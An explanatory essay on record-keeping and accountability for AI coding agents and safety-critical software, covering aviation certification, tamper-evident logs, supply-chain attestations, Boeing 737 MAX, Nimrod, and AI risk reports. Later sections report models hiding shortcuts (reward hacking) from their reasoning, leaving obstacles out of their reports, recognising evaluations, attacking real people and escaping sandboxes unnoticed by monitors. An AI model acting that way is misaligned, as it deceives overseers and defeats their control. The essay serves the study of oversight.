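Engineers cannot trace requirements to specific parts of a trained network. They can write the requirement that a camera system must detect other aircraft, but no particular weights correspond to an aircraft approaching from the left. Measuring which code the tests reached is also nearly worthless, because a single photograph may run every line of the program that operates the network. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, accepts in *Technical Discipline* that assurance of such systems cannot rely on traditional methods. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, explains why manufacturers want machine learning anyway. The writers, engineers at two helicopter makers and an avionics company, expect it to help with tasks that conventional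 engineering cannot readily solve, such as seeing in poor visibility.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has gone furthest in writing rules. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) explains that nobody can separate a model's behaviour from the data and learning process that produced it. The agency therefore wants evidence of how developers selected and labelled the data and whether the data represent the conditions of use. It also wants tests of the finished model and monitoring in service. For a trained network, evidence about the development process has to cover much of what a reader would look for in source code.

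These rules are not yet in force. In November 2025, partly in response to the EU's AI Act, EASA proposed detailed specifications for AI that assists people or works with them. The comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA had yet to respond in September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular parts of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) also released draft guidance on more advanced automation, including operations with no human user present, and took comments until 12 August.

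The industry standard for machine learning is also late. A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, an American engineering body, has been working since 2019 on the standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish it in June 2026. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026 and supporting information due in mid-2027. The FAA published a roadmap for AI safety in 2024, but Weitering (2024), in *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, reports that it set no dates. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of an American research project, still describes uncertainty about how to certify these systems with confidence.

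Manufacturers don't have to wait for the final version of EASA's guidance. EASA has been applying the draft to individual projects through special conditions, which are requirements it writes for a product that the existing rules don't fit. One candidate is a system from the company Daedalean that uses cameras to spot other aircraft, which EASA and the FAA have been assessing at the same time. When the American pilots' association AOPA reported on the project, no regulator had yet certified any safety-critical AI for civil aviation.

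EASA's conference paper also covers AI tools that aviation companies use in their own work, and this part applies more directly to coding agents. If someone fully and independently verifies a tool's output, the tool may not need approval. If a company relies on the output in safety-related work without that check, it should first qualify the tool to a standard that matches the risk. Developers of conventional aircraft software already follow a similar rule for compilers and testing tools. Under EASA's approach, the pharmacy's developer would have needed either independent verification of the agent's 4,000 lines or evidence that the agent was reliable enough for prescription software, and had neither.

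## What must a record contain to support accountability?

Suppose an investigator visits the pharmacy chain eight months after the release that removed the drug warning. The developer has left the company and the agent's working session is gone. The investigator has six questions and can answer them only from what the company kept.

| Question | What the company would need to have kept |
|---|---|
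| What did somebody request? | The original instruction to the agent and any later changes to it |
| Who or what acted? | The people involved, and the agent with its exact model version |
| Under whose authority? | Who let the agent edit the prescription program, and who let the developer approve changes to it |
| What did anybody check? | Every test and review, including failed runs, and the version of the code each one covered |
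| What did the signer see? | The files and reports the developer opened, and what they relied on |
| What exactly went live? | A fingerprint of the installed program |

An ordinary approval supplies a name, a time and a reference to the change. That answers part of the second question and little else.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out five conditions for auditing an AI agent after the fact. The auditor must be able to recover what the agent did, place each action in context, decide whether it complied with the rules, trace who was responsible, and trust that nobody has altered the evidence. One of the paper's examples shows why context matters. An agent looks up customer records and sends an email with a person's approval. If the log omits that a policy check had blocked an earlier version of the email, the auditor can't tell an ordinary message from a second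 attempt to get around the rules.

They also prove that if a rule depends on a fact the log never captures, nobody can tell from the log whether anyone broke the rule. Suppose the pharmacy chain requires a pharmacist to approve any change to the drug warnings, but its log gives approvers' names without their professions. The log then can't show whether any release complied, however many entries it has. The company therefore has to work out which questions it may face before it decides what to log.

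### A log that shows later changes

The investigator also needs to know that nobody has edited the log since the accident. A tamper-evident log makes edits detectable with a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string called its digest. The same file always gives the same digest, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. For the hash functions in common use, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same digest.

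Each entry's digest also covers the digest before it:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is the entry, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of text end to end. The first entry has no predecessor, so the log starts from a fixed value, *h*₀. To check the log, an auditor starts from *h*₀, recalculates every digest in order, and compares the results with the stored ones.

The table shows a log with five entries. Its digests are invented and much shorter than real ones. After the accident, somebody changes entry 3, writing instead that the developer opened all 61 files.

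| Entry | Event | Original digest | Digest recalculated after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The manager asks the agent for a faster prescription check | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | The agent submits 4,000 lines | a90b | a90b |
| 3 | The developer opens 3 of 61 files | 3b52 | d4f7 |
| 4 | The developer approves the change | 88ce | 05a9 |
| 5 | The company installs the program | e6a0 | 19cd |

If the forger changes only the text, the auditor calculates d4f7 for entry 3, finds 3b52 in the log, and knows that something is wrong. If the forger also replaces 3b52 with d4f7, the mismatch moves to entry 4, whose stored digest depended on the old value. The forger therefore has to replace the last three digests, which takes a computer a fraction of a second, and the rewritten log then passes every check.

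The only lasting trace of the forgery is that the log now ends in the digest 19cd instead of e6a0. This reveals the change only if somebody the forger can't influence kept a copy of e6a0. For example, the company could send its latest digest to its insurer every evening. The insurer would learn nothing about the company's business from the digest, but could later prove that the log had changed. In *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), a system for investigating accidents that involve several machines, the machine vendor, the software provider, the factory operator, the insurer and the regulator all hold the same digest.

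An outside copy also reveals entries missing from the end of the log. If the forger deletes entries 4 and 5, the first three still form a valid log. Recalculating the digests exposes a gap in the middle, but it exposes a missing end only if the auditor knows what the last digest should be. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, write that an auditor can detect a shortened log by recalculating the digests. This would work if the digests were registered with an outside service, which their design allows.

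The outside copy doesn't show who wrote an entry. Somebody could have added entry 4 under the developer's name that same afternoon, before the insurer received anything. With digital signatures, each person or program signs entries with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A colleague without the developer's key therefore can't forge the developer's approval.

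Signatures can't replace the outside copy either. In many companies a single logging service signs everything, so whoever controls its key can rewrite the log and sign it again. Outsiders can check signed logs without relying on the original system, which is why Nian and colleagues rank them as the strongest of four levels of protection. But an investigator who suspects the company won't accept a valid signature from the company's own key as proof that the log is unaltered. Even with signatures and an outside copy, anyone who steals the developer's key can approve changes in the developer's name, and whoever holds the keys can rewrite entries made since the last outside copy.

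These methods are well known, but builders of AI agents seldom report using them. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works on recording what agents do and found little mention of records protected this way.

### Events that nobody logged

Suppose an administrator bypassed the approval system and copied a different program onto the pharmacies' computers by hand. The log would still have five entries with correct digests, valid signatures and a matching outside copy, because these safeguards protect only recorded entries.

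Cross-references can expose some gaps in a record. In Du and Chen's system, each message between machines cites the messages that led to it, and the recipients issue receipts. If a robot's command cites an instruction that isn't in the log, the auditor knows it is missing. But if the planner influences the robot outside the recorded channel, the log shows no gap. Du and Chen state this as a limit on any auditor who works from records.

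Another approach is to make unrecorded actions difficult. Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, divide an agent system into four parts:

1. A planner, normally a language model, proposes an action.
2. A gateway compares the proposal with a "contract", which lists what the agent may do, for whom and until when, and then allows or refuses it.
3. An effector carries out allowed actions. It alone holds the passwords and keys needed to change anything.
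4. A recorder signs each event and links it to the one before.

After a run, a validator program checks that the contract was in force, that the gateway had allowed every recorded action, that nothing happened as a result of a refused one, and that the log entries are intact. If all four checks pass, the system issues a certificate. In one example, an agent that may look up share prices tries to place an order, and the gateway refuses. The validator rejects the run if the log shows a trade following from that request, but it can't detect a trade that was never logged. Rhodes and Kang therefore list complete logging as an assumption, and give the effector the only keys to make that assumption realistic.

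The certificate also does not show whether the agent's contract was well chosen. According to Farrag and Saber, the paper acknowledges that a valid proof shows only that the agent stayed within its contract. If the pharmacy's contract had allowed the agent to edit any file in the prescription program, the agent could have deleted the drug warning without violating the contract, and the validator would have issued a certificate for the run that put the patient in hospital.

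Recording all this adds little delay. Rhodes and Kang's prototype added about 2.7 milliseconds to a minimal task and 4.4% to the running time of a batch of simultaneous tasks. Nian and colleagues report a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for Aegis, a separate tool that checks each of an agent's actions before it happens and writes a signed, linked record. Aegis stopped all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless actions. A language model usually takes at least a second to respond, so the added delay is a poor reason not to keep such records. However, Aegis is more reliable at identifying the program that performed an action than at identifying the chain of people and agents who led it to do so, and an investigator may care more about the chain.

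If nobody kept a log, researchers can sometimes recover part of what happened from the agents' text. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's text as the agent writes. In groups of four to six agents, it matched pieces of text to the right agent 82% to 87% of the time. In a harder test, with every identifier removed, its accuracy was only 22% to 24%, compared with at most 4% for the other methods tested. The method can't show whether anyone broke a rule, and it works only if someone set it up beforehand.

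### From source code to installed program

The administrator who copied a program by hand left one clue, a mismatch between the installed program's digest and the approved one. Comparing the two is difficult because developers approve source code and pharmacies run a compiled program, so somebody has to show that the compiled program came from the approved source.

In-toto is a system for recording the steps in a software supply chain. The project's owner first signs a plan that states which steps the project must carry out, who may carry out each one, and how files pass from one step to the next (CNCF, *in-toto Joint Security Assessment*, 2019). Whoever performs a step then signs a record of it, called an attestation. In an example from Furuholm's *Securing Software Supply Chains with in toto* (2019), the record contains the command, the files that went in, the files that came out with their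 digests, and whether the command succeeded.

At the pharmacy chain, the record of the test run would include the digest of the source code the agent submitted. The build record would have to include the same digest for the source code, along with a digest of the finished program. Before installing the program, each pharmacy's computer could check the signatures, compare the digests at every handover, and refuse a program that didn't match. If the agent had added code after the tests, the digests would have differed and the installation would have failed. The same comparison would catch changes anyone made after the reviewer's approval.

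Three other methods fill in parts of this picture:

- SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a specification with graded levels of assurance. At the lower levels a project has to provide a record of how it built the program. Higher levels require a build service to sign that record and protect it from the project's own developers.
- Sigstore makes signing easier. Developers don't have to guard a secret key for years. They log in with an existing account, receive a certificate that expires within minutes, and the system enters the signature in a public log.
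- A reproducible build lets outsiders repeat the work. If several people compile the same source code with the same tools and get identical files, nobody has to trust the original builder's statement.

The last method works for compiling because a compiler can give the same output every time, but an agent's work is much harder to repeat. Du and Chen need fixed model weights, carefully controlled computing and a simulated environment that starts in the same state to repeat a run exactly. With a commercial model on someone else's servers, they can only run the task many times and estimate how often the same thing happens.

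These methods were designed mainly to guard against tampering. *In-Toto* (Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates its method on 30 attacks in which somebody had interfered with software on its way to users. But nobody tampered with the pharmacy's program. Every attestation would have been correct, because an authorised agent wrote the change, an authorised developer approved it, and customers got the same program that had passed the tests.

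Farrag and Saber write that in-toto, SLSA and Sigstore can establish that a step ran and that a named identity ran it, but not that a person reviewed the change. If a project makes code review a required step, the records will show that the reviewer signed, but not how many of the changed files the reviewer read. According to the *in toto spec*, in-toto assumes that the project's owner has arranged testing and code review so that they give meaningful guarantees.

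### What coding tools record about review

Farrag and Saber looked for a record of the reviewer's judgment where one would expect to find it. The September 2026 version of their study draws on 121 archived documents, 107 of them distinct, covering four coding tools (GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code), GitHub's controls for any change, and the vendors' terms. Farrag and Saber divided the work into nine events: assigning a task, approving a plan, writing the change, opening a pull request, running checks, reviewing, approving, merging into the shared code, and deploying. For each event they noted who may act, who did act, who has to check, and what record remains. They took the division of responsibility between vendor and user from the terms, which do not mention the individual events.

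Across the 36 combinations of four tools and nine events, the documents describe many records showing that somebody acted, but none showing that the user carried out the check that the terms require. Treude's earlier study of vendors' terms found the same requirement. In GitHub's audit log, the documented fields for a submitted review don't show whether the reviewer approved the change or only commented on it, or what they examined. GitHub keeps these entries for 180 days, so an investigator who looks after eight months won't find them. By comparison, the register in which a Qualified Person certifies medicines must stay available for at least five years. The pull request page normally still shows the approval after the log entry is gone, but not what the approver read.

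Records can be confusing even about who acted and whether a change was merged. Copilot's changes list the agent as author and the person who assigned the task as co-author. Claude Code posts its replies to reviewers under the person's own account, with a label in the text. Cursor's system for merging changes can leave a pull request marked "closed" on GitHub although Cursor has merged it, so an investigator who looked only at GitHub might conclude that the change was never merged.

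The study also counted 18 mechanisms for checking changes. Fifteen block work until the check is done, but thirteen of those are optional or can be bypassed. For nine of the fifteen, the vendor doesn't state whether the mechanism is on by default. Even a mandatory check may not achieve much. By default, GitHub's automated workflows don't run on Copilot's changes until a person clicks a button to approve them, but they then run whether or not that person has read the changes.

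One of the fifteen can approve changes without a person. Cursor sells a product that rates the risk of each change and can approve those below a limit set by the customer, unless an AI reviewer has reported a problem that needs a person's attention. GitHub announced a similar option on 1 September 2026, which is off by default. Older bots also approve changes automatically, but they follow fixed rules, such as accepting any minor update that passes its tests. Cursor's product assesses the particular change and then issues the same kind of approval a person would. GitHub's log has a field that marks AI actors. But Cursor's automations run under the account of whoever set them up or under a shared team account, and Farrag and Saber found no page saying that GitHub would mark the shared account as an AI.

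This is a study of documents, so a tool may keep records that its vendor doesn't describe, and teams may keep their own. Farrag and Saber collected the pages on 16 August 2026, and vendors change them often. They picked the tools for their prominence, leaving out OpenAI's Codex among others, and didn't collect GitHub's pages on build attestations. One person drew up most of the classification. A second, working independently, agreed on 23 of 25 decisions about the checking mechanisms, but most of the rest had no second reading. The study also found that nothing records the user's check. Other readers refuted five of eight claims of this kind, about missing features, but they went through the relevant pages again and didn't refute this one, so it is fairly convincing for these four tools on that date.

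Farrag and Saber cite a study in which Peralta and colleagues inspected 717 pull requests from agents in actual projects by hand. Only 15.4% of the accepted ones showed explicit involvement by a reviewer, and 5.5% had no visible interaction. Some reviewers may have read the code without leaving a comment, so these figures are a better measure of what was recorded than of how much reviewers read.

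### Recording the signer's reasons

Farrag and Saber mention the objection that no record could do better, but don't try to answer it. Reading code leaves no natural trace, and if a company makes everyone tick a box saying "I have read this", people will tick it whether or not they have read the code. The objection is right about the box, but it is less persuasive about a statement that somebody can compare with other evidence.

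Ojewale and colleagues propose a log for organisations that build or use language models. It includes both technical events, such as training a model or changing its settings, and people's decisions. An approval entry records the person responsible, their reasons, what exactly they approved, any conditions, and the reports they relied on. A waiver, which records permission to skip a normal safeguard, is a separate kind of entry with its own limits. In their example, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Investigators could look up which version had answered the customer, who had approved it and for which customers, without searching through old emails.

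The pharmacy's developer could have admitted in such an entry that they had read only three files and did not know what the tests covered. The investigator could compare the first admission with the record of opened files and the second with the list of tests. GitHub already has a feature that records why an AI changed the label on a reported bug, so storing a reason is technically feasible.

Ojewale and colleagues wrote demonstration software that prompts people for these details and links the entries as in the five-entry example. They haven't tested whether people answer honestly or whether investigators find the answers useful. Nian and colleagues point out that the log follows a model from training to monitoring but wasn't designed to record an agent's individual actions, retries and handovers. A software team would need both kinds of record. The agent's own written reasoning, if kept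 in the record, can be an unreliable explanation of what it did.

### When every field is full

A record with many completed fields is not necessarily a good one, though people may mistake it for one because fields are easy to count. *AuditCoder* (Huang, Zhou and Lyu, 2026) illustrates the difference with a system of AI agents that writes a program and its record together. Before writing any code, the system divides each task into parts and gives each part a permanent number, a goal and a description of its inputs and outputs. Every piece of code belongs to one numbered part, and the system records the results of checks and repairs under the same number. A reviewer who wonders why a function exists can look up the goal it serves.

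Huang and colleagues ran AuditCoder on 200 programming problems and examined the final records. On average, 97.25% of the records for a program's individual parts had something in all four required fields: the code, the description, the source of its inputs and the results of its checks. But 22 programs failed the hidden tests, and many of those must have had complete records, or the average could hardly have been so high. Huang and colleagues say the figure measures whether the fields are filled in, not whether their contents are correct.

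The record's contents can be wrong. A language model judged whether each part met its description, so a "passed" entry is one model's assessment of another's work. The record can also direct a reviewer to the wrong part of the program. In a separate experiment with one fault planted in each of 100 working programs, AuditCoder selected a region to repair in 93 of them, and in five of those the fault was elsewhere. The 97.25% figure comes from a single run with one model on short, self-contained problems. Nobody has measured whether the records help people review code.

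Wang and colleagues make a related distinction between information that influenced a decision and information that supports it. A record may show that the developer opened a test report at 3:40 and approved the change at 3:42. The report probably influenced the approval, but someone has to look at what the tests covered to find out whether it justified the approval.

If AuditCoder had written the pharmacy's change, one part might have had the goal "make the prescription check faster", along with its code, inputs and a passed check. If nobody had listed the drug warning as a requirement, no part would have covered it, and its disappearance would have left no field in the record empty.

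## When does a record mislead the person who relies on it?

A record can mislead people even if nobody has rewritten the log or invented test dates, as Ranbaxy did. Genuine documents have falsely reassured people about products far more dangerous than the pharmacy's program, including an airliner whose design changed after some of its approvers had stopped reviewing it.

### The 737 MAX and the change that went unreported

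The Boeing 737 MAX's engines are larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, and they tend to push its nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing therefore added MCAS, a function in the flight-control software that lowers the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 set off MCAS repeatedly until the aircraft dived into the Java Sea. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in a similar way on 10 March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people.

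MCAS originally acted only at high speed, required readings from two different kinds of sensor, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Flight tests then showed that the aircraft also handled poorly at low speed, so in March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. The new version could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, and a single sensor measuring the angle of the oncoming air could trigger it repeatedly.

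The US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2020), in *Timeline of Activities Leading to the Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX 8 Aircraft*, traced who at the FAA knew about Boeing's change to MCAS. Boeing submitted no certification documents detailing the change. The FAA's flight-test staff had heard of it, but key certification engineers and the officials who decide how much training pilots need said they had not. The FAA approved the aircraft in March 2017 but did not review MCAS in detail until January 2019, after the first crash.

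The training officials had relied on the old description. Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX, asked them in March 2016 to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and they agreed. That November, Forkner found out in a simulator that MCAS now worked at low speed, and told a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to the regulators. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the training officials. A jury acquitted Forkner the following year, after his lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had never told him about the change.

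At Boeing, Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, approved the stronger MCAS. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) interviewed him for *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*. Teal said he had not known that MCAS depended on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. He also had not known about a 2012 simulator session in which a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Teal told the committee that technical staff well below his level dealt with such details.

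Delegation made it less likely that anyone outside Boeing would notice. The FAA cannot check every part of an airliner, so the law allows it to authorise some of the manufacturer's own employees to approve work on its behalf. Boeing still pays these employees and decides on their promotions. The FAA at first delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. According to the House committee, several of these employees knew about the ten-second result and did not report it to the FAA. In 2013 one of them agreed to a plan to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing function, because calling it new might have meant more certification work and more pilot training.

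Boeing said in 2019 that the FAA had considered the final version of MCAS during certification. This may be true of the agency as a whole, since its flight-test staff knew of the change, but it did not help the officials whose decisions depended on the old figures. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), an FAA-convened panel of regulators from several countries, found that the certification documents contained no evaluation of MCAS as one complete function and that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's proposals independently.

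One remedy is for each approval to list the facts it depends on. If the decision about the manual had been conditional on MCAS working only at high speed, the March 2016 change would have reopened it. Congress took a related approach in December 2020, requiring manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can alter an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilot, and to report later changes to it. The FAA must also review critical design features itself before it can delegate them.

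This still depends on someone recognising that a change matters and being willing to report it. An expert panel set up under the same law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the work of its FAA representatives in a way that made interference harder, but that managers could still retaliate against them, for example through their pay or their place in the order of layoffs. Software teams can detect changes automatically, because any edit gives a file a new digest. But if every edit reopens every approval, the signer who already gets 60 changes a day will receive hundreds of notices and soon start dismissing them unread.

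### The safety case for the Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, minutes after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked into a bay where it met a very hot air duct. Charles Haddon-Cave (2009), a barrister asked by the British government to investigate, found in *The Nimrod Review* that the aircraft had a recent document arguing that it was safe.

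This type of document, called a safety case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case for the pharmacy's program might start from the claim that no patient receives two incompatible drugs without a warning. That claim is true if the list of dangerous pairs is complete, the program checks every prescription against it, and pharmacists see the warning and act on it. Each of these conditions needs its own evidence, such as a comparison with a published list, tests, and hours spent watching pharmacists at work. A reader who doubts the conclusion can then look for the weakest step. John McDermid was asking for evidence organised this way when he objected to standards that only prescribe activities.

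BAE Systems, which was responsible for the Nimrod's design, compiled the aircraft's safety case between 2001 and 2005 for a team at the Ministry of Defence. QinetiQ, another defence company, acted as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that people in all three organisations treated the safety case as paperwork because they assumed that the Nimrod, which had flown successfully for 30 years, was safe. When BAE Systems presented its work as finished in 2004, it had left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and more than 30% "unclassified", and did not make this clear to the Ministry team. QinetiQ signed off on the work without reading the reports.

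Thirty years of flying is real evidence, but most of it came before the Nimrod had been fully modified. The original hot duct dated from about 1969. Engineers extended the system in about 1979 and added permanent equipment for refuelling in the air in about 1989. The long record was therefore little evidence about the risks of combining all three. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the danger of fire and prevented the accident.

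He recommended calling the document a "risk case", keeping it short and readable, and writing it in-house as far as possible. Nancy Leveson went further in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argued that people whose task is to show that a system is safe will tend to find evidence that it is, so they should try to show that it is unsafe instead.

A search for dangers can also become routine. An adviser could write down ten easy objections, answer each of them, and produce a document that looks the same as one from a serious search that found nothing. One way to tell them apart would be to plant a false claim in the draft, as mutation testing does with faults in code. QinetiQ could not have found a planted claim without opening the reports. This would expose advisers who don't read, but it wouldn't reveal a danger nobody had thought of.

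### What a model writes about its own work

Investigators could question the people at Boeing and BAE Systems about what they had written. A coding agent's session leaves two kinds of evidence. The first is a log that a gateway or network equipment records from outside, showing the commands the agent ran, the files it changed and the tests that failed. The second is text the agent writes, including its reasoning as it works (its chain of thought) and its closing summary. The agent can't easily change a log it has no access to, but training shapes its reasoning and summary, as it does everything else the agent writes.

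The written reasoning has still been very useful. *CoT Monitoring*, a paper by OpenAI researchers, describes using one model to look for reward hacking by another. Reward hacking is taking a shortcut that earns a good score without doing the task, like the "return true" trick at StrongDM. Models often wrote their plans openly in their reasoning, and the monitor caught far more reward hacking when it could read that reasoning than when it saw only actions and results.

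A model's written reasoning can become a less reliable record of its work during training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's full safety report. The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, terms connected with shortcuts became 61% rarer in the reasoning, so someone who read only that text would have thought the model was improving. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

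If the 26% means an increase in the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model did not mention rose from 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer shown to the grader, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to leave more shortcuts unmentioned, although it comes from one small run. The model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts, so reading its reasoning would have caught many of them.

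The obvious remedy is to leave the reasoning ungraded, and Google gives this result as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes there. But a company can grade the reasoning without noticing. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* has a heading about Anthropic's disclosure that grading pressure had reached its models' reasoning "quite a lot".

Models are getting better at controlling how they write their reasoning. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* summarises OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra on more than 13,000 tasks. For reasoning of moderate length, Astra followed instructions to change how it wrote its reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5 Thinking. Astra also carried out some successful attacks in simulations without writing any reasoning. OpenAI added that this does not mean Astra routinely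 deceives its users.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, found the same trend across several companies. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The previous best was about 6 minutes. Recent models could also leave specified content out of their reasoning on request, but they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models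 do this in ordinary use.

A model's explanation may not match what it does, even when the explanation is long. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. An investigator who accepted the written reasoning would have concluded that the attack was an honest mistake.

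Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger who has followed this year's incidents with AI agents, would rather rely on detailed network logs than on AI monitors, according to Inc. Russia. Logs are better evidence of what happened, but someone still has to recognise which actions matter. AISI asked models to break out of a sandbox, an environment that restricts what an agent can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and it refused to try in 64% of all its runs. If it refused as often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of runs there. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

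A record can also be too large for a person to understand without help. Inc. Russia reports that in one incident about 12,000 agents coordinated their actions faster than people could record. Ryan Greenblatt, one of three outside auditors who examined the incident, said that nobody could have made sense of the data without AI. So even if the log is accurate, the person relying on it may read only a model's summary.

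Someone approving a coding agent's work should treat the agent's text as a lead to investigate. If the agent admits to weakening a test, that is an excellent reason to stop the release, but the absence of such an admission proves little. Signers should be especially suspicious of the closing summary, because it is often all that they read when they are busy. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that its newest models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Comparing the summary with the log of failed commands would reveal some of these omissions, but it would not show why the agent acted as it did, which current methods often can't determine.

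### Low risk on weak evidence

A company that wants to release a model nobody can read has to argue from tests, monitoring and its knowledge of how it trained the model. Anthropic publishes such arguments in its risk reports. In its 186-page report from August 2026, the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a guide for security specialists. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic also disclosed in the report that a safeguard against chemical and biological misuse had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months.

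METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment section and published its findings on 20 October 2026. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

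METR and Anthropic agree on the conclusion but disagree about what supports it, which matters to anyone relying on Anthropic's report later. If a model is safe because it is well trained, that reason may still hold after an upgrade, but if it is safe because it is too weak to do great harm, every more capable model needs a new argument. The report covers the situation in July, and Anthropic has released stronger models since.

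METR's doubt about the methods can be framed as a question about how often a misaligned model would have passed the same tests. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models, 100 are misaligned and all 900 sound ones pass. If 90 of the misaligned models also pass, they make up 9.1% of the 990 that passed. The share was 10% before the tests, so the company has learned almost nothing from them. If only ten misaligned models pass, the share falls to 1.1%, but a list of passed tests looks the same in both cases.

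Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, which would make good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Later results from AISI's pre-release testing of Mythos 5.2 support the concern. In 96% of runs, the model considered whether it was in an evaluation. That doesn't mean it behaved differently as a result, and cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic says little about whether, or how much, this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

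Redwood Research, another organisation working on AI safety, suggests that developers could in theory measure how well a model can evade detection, and use that to decide how far to trust a clean result. This would improve on counting passed tests, but a model might deliberately do badly on the measurement and so look incapable of hiding anything.

An outside reviewer can't read the weights any better than the company can, but it can see material that the public does not. For an earlier review, in March 2026, METR (2026) received five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of a report, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In October, METR saw examples that readers of the public version could not, and these led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

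A review can also make the company change its account. After METR examined Anthropic's February report on the risk that models might automate AI research, it published two versions of its review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report in line with the second. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states whether the companies had removed anything important to its conclusions. This is a simple way to keep an edited record from misleading people, as long as the companies showed the reviewer everything.

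### Who chooses and pays the auditor

METR's reviews have depended on companies agreeing to take part. In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. The audits will be annual, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law prevents these companies from declining an audit in a bad year. The audits' usefulness will depend partly on who picks and pays the auditor.

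Accountants have faced this conflict of interest too. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and another $27 million for other services, so an auditor who upset the client risked losing both. After Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor, restricted what else an auditor may sell to the same client, and created a board to inspect audit firms, but the client still pays the auditor.

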